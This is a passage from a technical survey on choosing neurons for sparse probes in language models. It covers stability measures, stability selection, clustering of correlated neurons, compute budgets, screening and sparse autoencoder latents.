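Here r is the number of shared neurons, k the size of each support and d the number of candidates. Two random supports share k²/d neurons on average, which gives an index of zero, and identical supports give 1. The supports {A, E} and {B, E} share one neuron. If A, B, E and F are the only candidates, two random pairs also share one on average, so the index is zero. If the candidates are BERT's 768 output neurons, the index is 0.50.

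The consistency index requires supports of equal size, but a lasso with a fixed penalty can select nine neurons in one run and twelve in the next. A measure by Nogueira and others allows for this. Jiang, Haiminen and colleagues (2020), in *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results*, chose it because, of the existing measures, only this one meets five requirements, including a constant expected value under random selection and a maximum that only identical supports reach. If $\hat p_j$ is the share of M runs that select neuron j, and $\bar k$ is the average size of the support, then

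$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}$$

The numerator is small when each neuron appears in almost all supports or almost none. The denominator is the numerator's expected value if each run chose its neurons at random. When all supports have the same size, the measure equals the average consistency index. For forward selection with 100 examples per class, the measure is 0.42 with four candidates and 0.71 with 768. When the candidates far outnumber the selected neurons, the correction for chance has little effect, so the measure is close to the average share of neurons that two supports have in common.

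### Credit for near-duplicates

All these measures treat B as a complete replacement for A, even though the two carry almost the same signal. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, compare several measures that give credit for such swaps and recommend SMA-Count. For two supports of sizes $k_1$ and $k_2$ that share r neurons, it is

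$$\frac{r + c - \mathbb{E}[r+c]}{\sqrt{k_1 k_2} - \mathbb{E}[r+c]}$$

The credit c is the smaller of two counts, both restricted to neurons that the supports don't share. The first is the number of these neurons in the first support that have a close partner among those in the second, and the other is the same count in the opposite direction. Bommert and Rahnenführer treat two variables as partners if their absolute correlation is at least 0.9. The expected value depends on how the variables correlate, so they estimate it from 10,000 random draws. The supports {A, E} and {B, E} share E and get credit for A and B, so they score 1.

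A cutoff at 0.9 gives no credit for a correlation of 0.89. Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, avoid the cutoff by comparing everything that a linear probe could compute from each support. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the projections onto the linear combinations of each support's variables, the similarity is

$$\tau = \operatorname{trace}(P_1 P_2)$$

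For two single neurons, τ is their squared correlation, or 0.81 for A and B. Zhang and colleagues give an example from breast cancer research in which two pairs of genes have no gene in common, so their Jaccard similarity is zero. But each gene in one pair has a near-copy in the other, with correlations of 0.974 and 0.994. If the genes are otherwise uncorrelated, τ is about 1.94 out of a possible 2.

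These adjusted measures use only the activations, not the labels, so they can miss a swap that makes the probe less accurate. Within each class, neurons E and F correlate as strongly as A and B do. A measure based on those correlations would count replacing E with F in the support {A, E} as harmless, although the swap lowers accuracy from 75% to 69%. It is therefore safe to give credit for a swap only if the probe still works after the researcher makes the swap and refits the probe.

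### Re-testing the hallucination neurons

When Cavus and colleagues re-examined hallucination neurons, they used resampling to test whether the selection was stable. For each of three question sets, they refitted the lasso to five bootstrap samples, with all 348,160 feedforward neurons of Gemma 3 4B as candidates. They also counted how many of the originally selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron, and how many appeared in an equally long list of neurons ranked by ridge weight.

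| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated with an unselected neuron | Average Jaccard | Approximate overlap between runs | Also on the ridge list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 6.4 of 10 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 6.5 of 8 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 2.5 of 4 | 0 |

The approximate overlap is the number of shared neurons that would give the reported Jaccard similarity if all supports had the size shown.

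Cavus and colleagues treat a Jaccard similarity below 0.7 as a warning sign, so all three lists fail. They describe this cutoff as an empirical guideline. It is stricter for short lists, since two ten-neuron lists can differ by one neuron and still pass, but two four-neuron lists must be identical. The selections are still far from arbitrary, because two random sets of ten from 348,160 neurons would almost never share one.

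Five resamples give little information about the stability of individual neurons. A neuron that the lasso selects half the time has a 19% chance of being selected in at least four of five resamples, which would make it look stable.

The other two diagnostics are harder to interpret. Many neurons may have a close partner among the 348,160, so finding one for 19 of the 22 selected neurons could be ordinary. Checking this would require the same count for randomly chosen neurons. The small overlap with ridge isn't evidence of instability, because lasso and ridge can rank neurons differently even with unlimited data.

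The re-test also changed the original procedure in ways that affect which neurons are selected, so its Jaccard values don't measure the stability of the original list. Gao and colleagues tuned their penalty and selected about 35 neurons in this model, while Cavus and colleagues fixed the penalty and selected ten or fewer. Cavus and colleagues also labeled whole responses instead of the tokens that state the answer, and they counted explicit refusals as incorrect, so their probes may partly detect refusals.

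Detection did replicate. Probes trained and tested on the same question set reached an AUC of 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.97 on BioASQ. On NQ-Open, the AUC varied considerably between runs of the same procedure, from 0.63 in one to 0.70 in another.

Cavus and colleagues also claim that detection on TriviaQA and BioASQ was better in their re-test than in the original study, but they compare different quantities. For TriviaQA, they compare a gap of 0.311 with the original's 0.149. Their gap is the probe's AUC minus 0.5, the AUC of guessing. The original gap is the accuracy of the selected neurons minus that of random neurons, which already do better than guessing. The original probe's accuracy was 76.9%, which would correspond to an AUC of about 0.85, or a gap of 0.35 over guessing, if its scores were normally distributed in each class. The re-test's accuracy on TriviaQA, averaged over the two classes,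 was lower, at 71.2%.

The BioASQ figures also come from probes with different training data. Gao and colleagues tested a probe trained on TriviaQA, while the re-test's main figure comes from a probe trained on BioASQ. When Cavus and colleagues applied their TriviaQA probe to the other datasets, its class-averaged accuracy was 78.1% on BioASQ and 65.3% on NQ-Open. Gao and colleagues reported 71.0% and 70.7%.

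### Stability selection

Resampling can also choose the neurons. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run a method such as the lasso on about 100 random halves of the data and record how often it selects each variable. If $\hat\Pi_j(\lambda)$ is the share of halves in which variable j is selected at penalty λ, the final support contains every variable for which

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \hat\Pi_j(\lambda) \ge \pi$$

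They recommend a threshold π between 0.6 and 0.9.

To test the method, they took the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that only those six could carry information about vitamin production. An ordinary lasso with a penalty chosen by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by selection frequency instead, four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones.

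The method comes with a limit on false selections. Let q be the average number of variables that the base method selects from a half-sample over the range of penalties, and p the number of candidates. The expected number V of irrelevant variables in the final support then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

For the feedforward neurons of Gemma 3 4B and a threshold of 0.9, the lasso could select up to 527 neurons from each half, and the final list would still contain at most one irrelevant neuron on average.

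The bound relies on two assumptions. The base method must select irrelevant variables no more often than random guessing would, which is a weak requirement. The irrelevant variables must also be exchangeable. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that this essentially means the method is equally likely to select any of them. Neurons are unlikely to satisfy this second assumption. In Zhao and Yu's three-variable example, the irrelevant variable is a mixture of the two relevant ones, and the lasso selects it first. It would probably do so in nearly every half-sample, so the irrelevant variable would have a selection frequency close to 1.

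For such cases, Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose the randomized lasso. In every run, it multiplies each variable's penalty by a random factor, so the irrelevant variable is sometimes at a disadvantage and is selected less often. They prove that it can find the true support even when the irrepresentable condition fails, if a different and typically weaker condition on the correlations holds. In the vitamin data, the randomized lasso separated all six real genes from the shuffled ones.

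Shah and Samworth drop the exchangeability assumption by changing what the bound covers. They run the base method on both halves of every random split and bound the number of rarely selected variables in the final support. Suppose the base method selects 50 of 1,000 variables on average and the threshold is 0.6. The final support then contains, on average, at most a quarter as many variables with below-average selection probability as a single run would. The guarantee holds for any data, but it doesn't cover an irrelevant neuron that the base method selects reliably.

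Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that results barely change for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, but *Integrated path stability selection* (2024) cites later work that found results sensitive to the threshold even within that range. The same paper proposes adding up information along the whole range of penalties instead of using only each variable's highest selection frequency.

Selection frequencies can also be too low. In *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, Harris and Breheny (2025) simulated datasets with 50 examples and 500 variables, four of which had real effects of different strengths. The lasso selected one of these four from 64% of fresh datasets but only 35% of bootstrap samples. For the weakest, the frequency fell from 19% to 10%, and only the strongest stayed at 100%. Bootstrapping shrinks the lasso's weights further toward zero, and in a related simulation,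 most of the extra shrinkage came from the combined effect of many irrelevant variables. Harris and Breheny report largely the same bias with subsamples and the whole range of penalties.

A threshold of 0.6 would therefore reject a variable that the lasso selects in 64% of new datasets. The same bias may have lowered the Jaccard similarities in the hallucination re-test, which also used bootstrap samples.

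### How near-duplicates split the frequency

Stability selection can discard useful neurons when they are correlated. Suppose forward selection with k = 2 is run on random halves of a dataset with 200 examples per class. On average, it selects E in 100% of the halves, A in 55%, F in 30% and B in 15%. A threshold of 0.6 keeps only E, which reaches 67% accuracy on its own, worse than every pair that forward selection returned.

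Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, analyze this effect, known as vote splitting. If several variables are equally good stand-ins for one hidden cause, the lasso tends to pick one of them at random. With ten stand-ins, each is selected in about 10% of runs, even though nearly every run selects one of them. For a simple case with two stand-ins and one other relevant variable, Faletto and Bien prove that as the amount of data grows, the lasso almost always selects one stand-in and then the other variable before the second stand-in.

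One of their simulations used 200 examples with ten proxies for a strong hidden cause, ten weaker relevant variables and 80 irrelevant ones. The proxies were the best predictors available, but many of the weaker variables had higher selection frequencies. As a result, stability selection predicted worse than the plain lasso for most support sizes.

### Reporting clusters of neurons

Faletto and Bien address this by grouping correlated variables and counting a group as selected whenever a run selects any of its members. In the forward-selection example, the group {A, B} is then selected in 70% of runs and {E, F} in 100%, so both pass. The error guarantees of stability selection still hold, but they apply to groups instead of single variables.

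The correlations for this grouping should again be computed within each class. One can start from the neurons that appear in at least one support and look for other neurons strongly correlated with each, rather than compute all 60 billion correlations between Gemma's feedforward neurons.

Faletto and Bien then replace each group with a weighted average of its members, for example weighting each member by how often runs select it. Averaging noisy copies of one signal reduces the noise. For A and B, a plain average does as well as A alone. Averaging E and F keeps their shared noise but halves E's mean difference, so a probe on the average is only 59% accurate, compared with 85% for a probe that can subtract F from E. For neurons, it is safer to report the groups but fit the probe to individual members.

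Gopakumar and colleagues instead add a penalty that pulls the weights of related variables together. In a model of hospital readmissions, this made the selected variables more stable without reducing predictive accuracy. But it has the same weakness as the previous remedy, because E and F need large weights of opposite sign, and pulling those weights together would stop F from canceling E's noise.

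Clustering also requires choosing where one group ends and the next begins. Zhang and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on this choice, and that a variable may be nearly a combination of several others without being close to any one of them. Their alternative returns several complete supports, each of which spans nearly the same linear combinations as most of the supports from the resampled data. On a simulated dataset with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection selected no variables and had a mean squared error of 17.4. Cluster stability selection selected eight variables, with an error of 9.2, while their method returned supports of 12 variables, with an error of 0.3. For the breast cancer genes, a list of supports would show that a model can use either gene in each correlated pair, without suggesting that it needs both.

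### What an unstable list means

He and Yu (2010), in *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery*, and Bommert and Rahnenführer describe several sources of instability that call for different responses. With too few examples, a method selects variables that happen to fit the sample, and accuracy on new data suffers. He and Yu cite a mathematical model of gene selection in which a stable list requires at least thousands of samples. When some variables are near-duplicates, the list changes but the accuracy does not, and clustering helps. Quite different sets can also carry the same information even when their members are not closely correlated. Clustering doesn't help there, and neither pair of researchers knew of a stability measure that recognizes such sets.

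Testing each run's set of selected neurons on held-out data helps to separate these cases. If the sets differ but all predict well, the detector is sound, and its list of neurons is one of many that work.

In the hallucination re-test, for example, the four neurons selected on NQ-Open and the eight selected on BioASQ have none in common. Yet the NQ-Open probe, applied to BioASQ without retraining, ranked false answers above true ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81, although its cutoff no longer fitted and its class-averaged accuracy was only 54%. An unstable list can also contain stable neurons. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was selected on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and again on BioASQ in MedGemma, a medical version of the model. A neuron that is selected repeatedly is a better candidate for closer study than one that appears in a single list.

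If a second sample would replace a third of the selected neurons, a researcher can't say that the concept is located in exactly these neurons, or treat a neuron's absence from the list as evidence that it is uninformative. A count such as "ten neurons encode hallucination" may be just as unstable.

A stable list can still be wrong. In the forward-selection example, going from 100 to 1,000 examples per class raises the average Jaccard similarity from 0.61 to 0.92. But it also lowers the chance of finding the best pair, E and F, from about 30% to 6%, because forward selection more reliably starts with A.

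Even so, measuring stability can help detect selection errors that are not apparent from prediction accuracy. Jiang and colleagues simulated 17,600 datasets in which six variables mattered and compared four selection methods. Less stable selections tended to contain more irrelevant variables, while prediction error was not clearly related to false selections. In two of the most difficult correlation patterns, random forests, which average many decision trees, had the lowest prediction error but missed more of the relevant variables than the other methods did. In some settings, they missed all six.

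## Choosing a method for a large model

A researcher can run every selection method on a few hundred neurons in an afternoon and compare the results. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 feedforward neurons, and at that scale some methods need more memory than most computers have. The usual solution is to shorten the list first with a method that needs fewer computing resources, but this can remove neurons that a better method would have chosen.

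### Time and memory

The table gives the approximate compute and memory each method needs for n examples, p candidate neurons and a support of size k, ignoring constant factors. T is the number of passes through the data that a penalized fit needs, which can range from tens to thousands. The memory column excludes the memory needed to store the activations.

| Method | Time | Extra memory | How it reads the activations |
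|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, correlation, t | np | p | One pass, streaming |
| One-input probes | np | p | A few passes, streaming |
| Average precision, mutual information | np log n | n | One neuron at a time, all examples together |
| Lasso, ridge, elastic net | Tnp | n + p | T passes; can stream |
| Matching pursuit | npk + nk³ | nk + p | About k passes, streaming |
| Forward selection with refits | npk³ | nk | k passes, one neuron at a time |
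| Pruning by weight, halving each round | Tnp | n + p | Like the lasso, on a shrinking table |
| Pruning one neuron at a time (squared error) | np² + p³ | p² | One pass to compute covariances |
| Gaussian probe with forward selection | np² + npk³ | p² | One pass for covariances, then k more |
| Latent-variable probe with forward selection | Tnp + npk | n + p | T passes, then k more |
| Exact search by cutting planes | np plus one fit per cut, up to about pᵏ cuts | p per cut | Full table, many times |

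A method streams if it can process a batch of examples, update running totals and discard the batch. Mean difference needs only a count for each class and, for each neuron, one sum per class. Correlation and the t-statistic also need sums of squares. Average precision can't stream because it sorts a neuron's activations over all the examples, but it can process one neuron at a time.

The lasso works with streamed data but needs many passes over the same examples. Programs that adjust one weight at a time, such as glmnet, work best with the full table in memory, because each adjustment reads one neuron's activations across all examples. Checking stability by resampling multiplies the computation for any of these methods by the number of resamples.

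### A budget for 348,160 neurons

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 labeled examples and stores one activation per neuron for each. At 32-bit precision, every activation takes four bytes, so the table takes

$$10{,}000 \times 348{,}160 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 14 \text{ GB}$$

A well-equipped laptop can hold Gemma's table, but a program that converts the numbers to 64-bit precision needs 28 GB, and one that also makes a z-scored copy needs 56 GB. Llama 3.3 70B has about 2.3 million feedforward neurons, so its table would take 92 GB even before conversion or copying. Saving every token, at 200 tokens per example, would increase Gemma's table to 2.8 TB, so it makes sense to pool the tokens before saving.

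The running sums for mean difference take only 2.8 MB, regardless of the number of examples. Methods that need the covariance of every pair of neurons take far more memory. The covariance matrix for Gemma's feedforward neurons has 121 billion entries and takes 485 GB, and the Gaussian probe needs one for each class.

Running the language model usually takes more computation than applying a simple filter. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so Gemma needs about 16 quadrillion operations for two million tokens, while computing the mean differences takes 3.5 billion. Streaming saves memory, but a method that needs a second pass must either rerun the model or read saved activations.

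The lasso is much faster when the table fits in memory. Reading the table 1,000 times takes about five minutes at 50 GB per second, a plausible speed for a laptop's memory, but about two hours from a disk that delivers 2 GB per second. Forward selection of ten neurons needs about 3.5 million fits, which take nearly ten hours at a hundredth of a second each. Matching pursuit needs only about ten passes over the table to select the same number of neurons.

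Searching one layer at a time saves memory, because the activations of one Gemma layer take only 410 MB. But this search can't find two neurons in different layers that work well together.

### Screening first

Most researchers select neurons in two stages, as Gurnee and colleagues did for both exact search and iterative pruning. A filter that needs little compute, usually mean difference, reduces the candidates to a shortlist, and a more compute-intensive method selects from it.

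Storing the activations of a shortlist of 1,000 neurons takes 40 MB instead of 14 GB for the full set, and storing their covariance matrix takes 4 MB instead of 485 GB. This makes it easy to prune one neuron at a time or fit a Gaussian probe, which are both impractical on the full set.

A filter can discard a useful neuron, as the four-neuron example shows. Suppose the filter keeps the three neurons with the largest mean differences, A, B and E, and discards F, so that no second stage can select it. The best remaining pair, A and E, has an accuracy of 75%, while E and F would have reached 85%. Using all three remaining neurons still gives 75%, compared with 87% for A, E and F.

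### Keeping useful neurons in the shortlist

The simplest precaution is to make the shortlist as long as the second stage can handle. A shortlist of 20,000 neurons takes only 800 MB. A long shortlist can include neurons that look weak but not useless on their own. For example, if F had a mean difference of 0.2 instead of zero, it would be only 54% accurate alone but 80% accurate with E.

Lengthening the shortlist helps much less when a neuron's mean difference is exactly zero. If such a neuron were ranked at random, it would have a 0.3% chance of making a shortlist of 1,000 and a 6% chance of making one of 20,000. In practice its chances are lower, because many neurons carry at least a little information about a typical concept.

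A second screen on the probe's errors can find F:

1. Fit a probe to a few neurons from the first shortlist.
2. Subtract the predicted probability from the true label to get the error on every example.
3. Correlate these errors with every neuron, including the discarded ones.
4. Add the neurons with the largest absolute correlations to the shortlist.

If the first probe is a linear regression on A, B and E, the correlation between F and the probe's errors is −0.34. With 10,000 examples, the strongest correlation among 348,160 pure-noise neurons would be only about 0.05. F correlates with the errors because including E in the probe adds E's noise to them, and F tracks that noise. This screen takes one more pass through the activations.

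The first probe must be small or well regularized, because one that fits the training labels almost perfectly leaves too few errors for the screen to use. The screen can also easily miss a pair of neurons that are each nearly useless alone, because it requires one of them to be in the probe already.

The third option is to use a lasso as the screen, with a penalty weak enough to keep far more neurons than the final probe will use. In the four-neuron example, any penalty below 0.43 keeps F. The lasso needs many passes instead of one, but under the budget above they take only minutes if the table fits in memory. It may still leave out near-duplicates, which matters if the goal is to list every informative neuron.

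Sometimes it is best not to screen neurons. If the second stage is a lasso that can run on the full table, filtering first saves little computation. The newest exact solvers can also search far longer shortlists than the 50 neurons per layer that Gurnee and colleagues used.

### Selecting autoencoder features

Many researchers now select from the learned features, or latents, of a sparse autoencoder instead of from neurons. They hope that each latent represents one concept, so that a sparse probe needs fewer latents than neurons.

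The selection methods stay the same for autoencoder latents, but storage gets easier. A table of 10,000 examples and 512,000 latents would take more than 20 GB if it listed every value. If only 64 latents are active at the token being probed, storing just those values and their positions takes about 5 MB. Training the autoencoder takes more resources than storing its latents.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this approach on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean differences and trained a lasso probe on them. They then tested whether adding these probes would help a researcher who already had five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. The autoencoder probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score.

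The autoencoder probes also gave no improvement on average when training examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French.

The comparison is better evidence about detection than about selection, because the ordinary probes could use the layer's whole output, while the autoencoder probes had at most 128 inputs. It therefore doesn't show whether 16 latents are better or worse than 16 neurons. Accuracy also rose with the number of latents, possibly because concepts are spread over many latents or because mean difference picks poor small sets. Comparing mean difference with joint selection at the same k would help distinguish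 these explanations.

Tillman and Mossing (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They trained probes on a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of movie reviews. Their autoencoder had 512,000 latents and was trained on 136 billion tokens. They ranked the latents by mean difference and found that keeping about 1,000 generally worked best. These probes outperformed probes on the raw activations.

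The two studies may disagree partly because they combined tokens differently. Tillman and Mossing took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a passage, while Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also tried maxima, the share of datasets on which latents beat the ordinary last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes learn which tokens to weight most. An advantage for autoencoder features can therefore come partly from a better way of combining tokens.

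Tillman and Mossing saw no difference in performance between lasso and ridge penalties, so the choice may hardly matter for a detector after screening. It matters for selection because only the lasso shortens the list further.

Autoencoder features also create their own selection problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that detect a word's first letter. One latent in Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". A separate latent for "short" encoded the first letter instead. They call this absorption and found it in every autoencoder they tested. Training encourages it because the autoencoder can represent "short" with one active latent instead of two.

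A mean-difference screen handles absorption badly. Suppose the main latent has an activation of 1 on 95% of positive examples, and a latent for one word has an activation of 5 on another 1%. Both are 0 everywhere else, so their mean differences are 0.95 and 0.05. The screen will probably discard the second latent, even though it covers examples that the first one misses. A second screen on the probe's errors would be more likely to keep it.

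The weakness also appears in artificial data, which suggests that it isn't specific to language models. On activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from known features, the best autoencoders' latents detected their matching features with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. Logistic regression had an advantage because it trained on the correct labels and could use every coordinate. Still, the comparison shows that information can be easy to read from activations even when no single latent represents it cleanly.

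### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several studies from 2026 cast doubt on this, which makes neurons more attractive as inputs to a sparse probe. Using neurons directly also avoids having to train an autoencoder and losing the information it fails to reconstruct.

Arora and colleagues give the most direct evidence on sparsity. In their test of singular and plural verbs, they kept the activations of about 200 feedforward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and replaced all the others with averages, which reproduced the model's choice almost perfectly. Replacing only those 200 removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoder features in this test.

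The result depended on the method used to rank neurons. With a common method for estimating each neuron's effect on the output, neurons were somewhat less sparse than autoencoder features, but a better estimate eliminated the difference. A poor selection method can therefore make a basis look less sparse than it is, which is also a risk when comparing sparse probes.

The main test used four kinds of sentence built from templates, with 300 training pairs for each. Its results make feedforward neurons a reasonable first choice for sparse probing, but the test involved no probes, so it doesn't show that a k-sparse probe on neurons would match one on autoencoder features.

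In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable on their own. In preliminary checks of Qwen3 32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

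Splitting every neuron into its positive and negative halves before the screen could improve screening with little extra computation. Neuron H, from the discussion of filters, has a mean difference of zero, but its positive half averages about 1 with the concept and about 0 without it. Splitting would therefore let H pass the screen, but it would also double the number of candidates.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6 35B to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3% of its activations. A mean over all examples therefore includes many activations that hardly affect the model. Zeroing the weak ones before screening might improve the shortlist, but it could also discard information that a probe can use even if the model barely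 uses it.

Cammarata also co-wrote the Tigges paper, so the two aren't independent. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the techniques apply to models with secret architectures.

In work published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Individual neurons can therefore be clear even when the information about a fact is spread across many of them. In that case, a very small support will miss most of the neurons involved.

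In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without labeled examples. They used the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, automatically written descriptions of the neuron, and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

Choosing neurons by their descriptions could supplement a mean-difference screen, especially for rare concepts with few labeled examples. But it would still miss neuron F if F responds only to sentence length, because F's description wouldn't suggest that it helps detect the concept.

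### Which method to use

The right method depends on what the researcher wants to know, how many neurons and examples there are, and how strongly the neurons correlate within each class. The boundaries in the table are rough. Running a correlation ranking with the same k is also worthwhile in every case, because it takes seconds and shows whether the slower method improved on it.

| Aim | Neurons | Examples | Correlation | Suggested method |
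|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one promising neuron | Any number | Hundreds or more | Any | Correlation ranking, or t with separate variances if the concept is rare |
| Build a small detector | Any number | A few hundred | Any | Correlation ranking, with k chosen on validation data |
| Build a small detector | Any number | Thousands | Weak | Correlation ranking or lasso, then a refit |
| Build a small detector | Up to a few thousand | Several times the number of neurons | Strong | Pruning with a weak ridge penalty, then swaps |
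| Build a small detector | Hundreds of thousands | Thousands | Strong | Long shortlist, second screen on errors, then forward selection and swaps |
| Show that no other k neurons fit the training data better | Up to tens of thousands | Thousands, preferably more than there are neurons | Any, but harder if strong | Exact search, starting from the best set found so far |
| Compare many sets within one layer's output | Up to about 2,000 | Thousands | Any | Latent-variable probe, then refits of the best sets |
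| List the neurons that respond to a concept | Any number | Thousands | Weak | Correlation ranking, confirmed on new examples |
| List the neurons that respond to a concept | Any number | Thousands | Strong | Correlation ranking or elastic net, reported as groups of correlated neurons |
| Find which neurons can replace one another in a probe | Up to tens of thousands | Thousands | Strong | Exact search for all near-optimal sets, repeated on resampled data |
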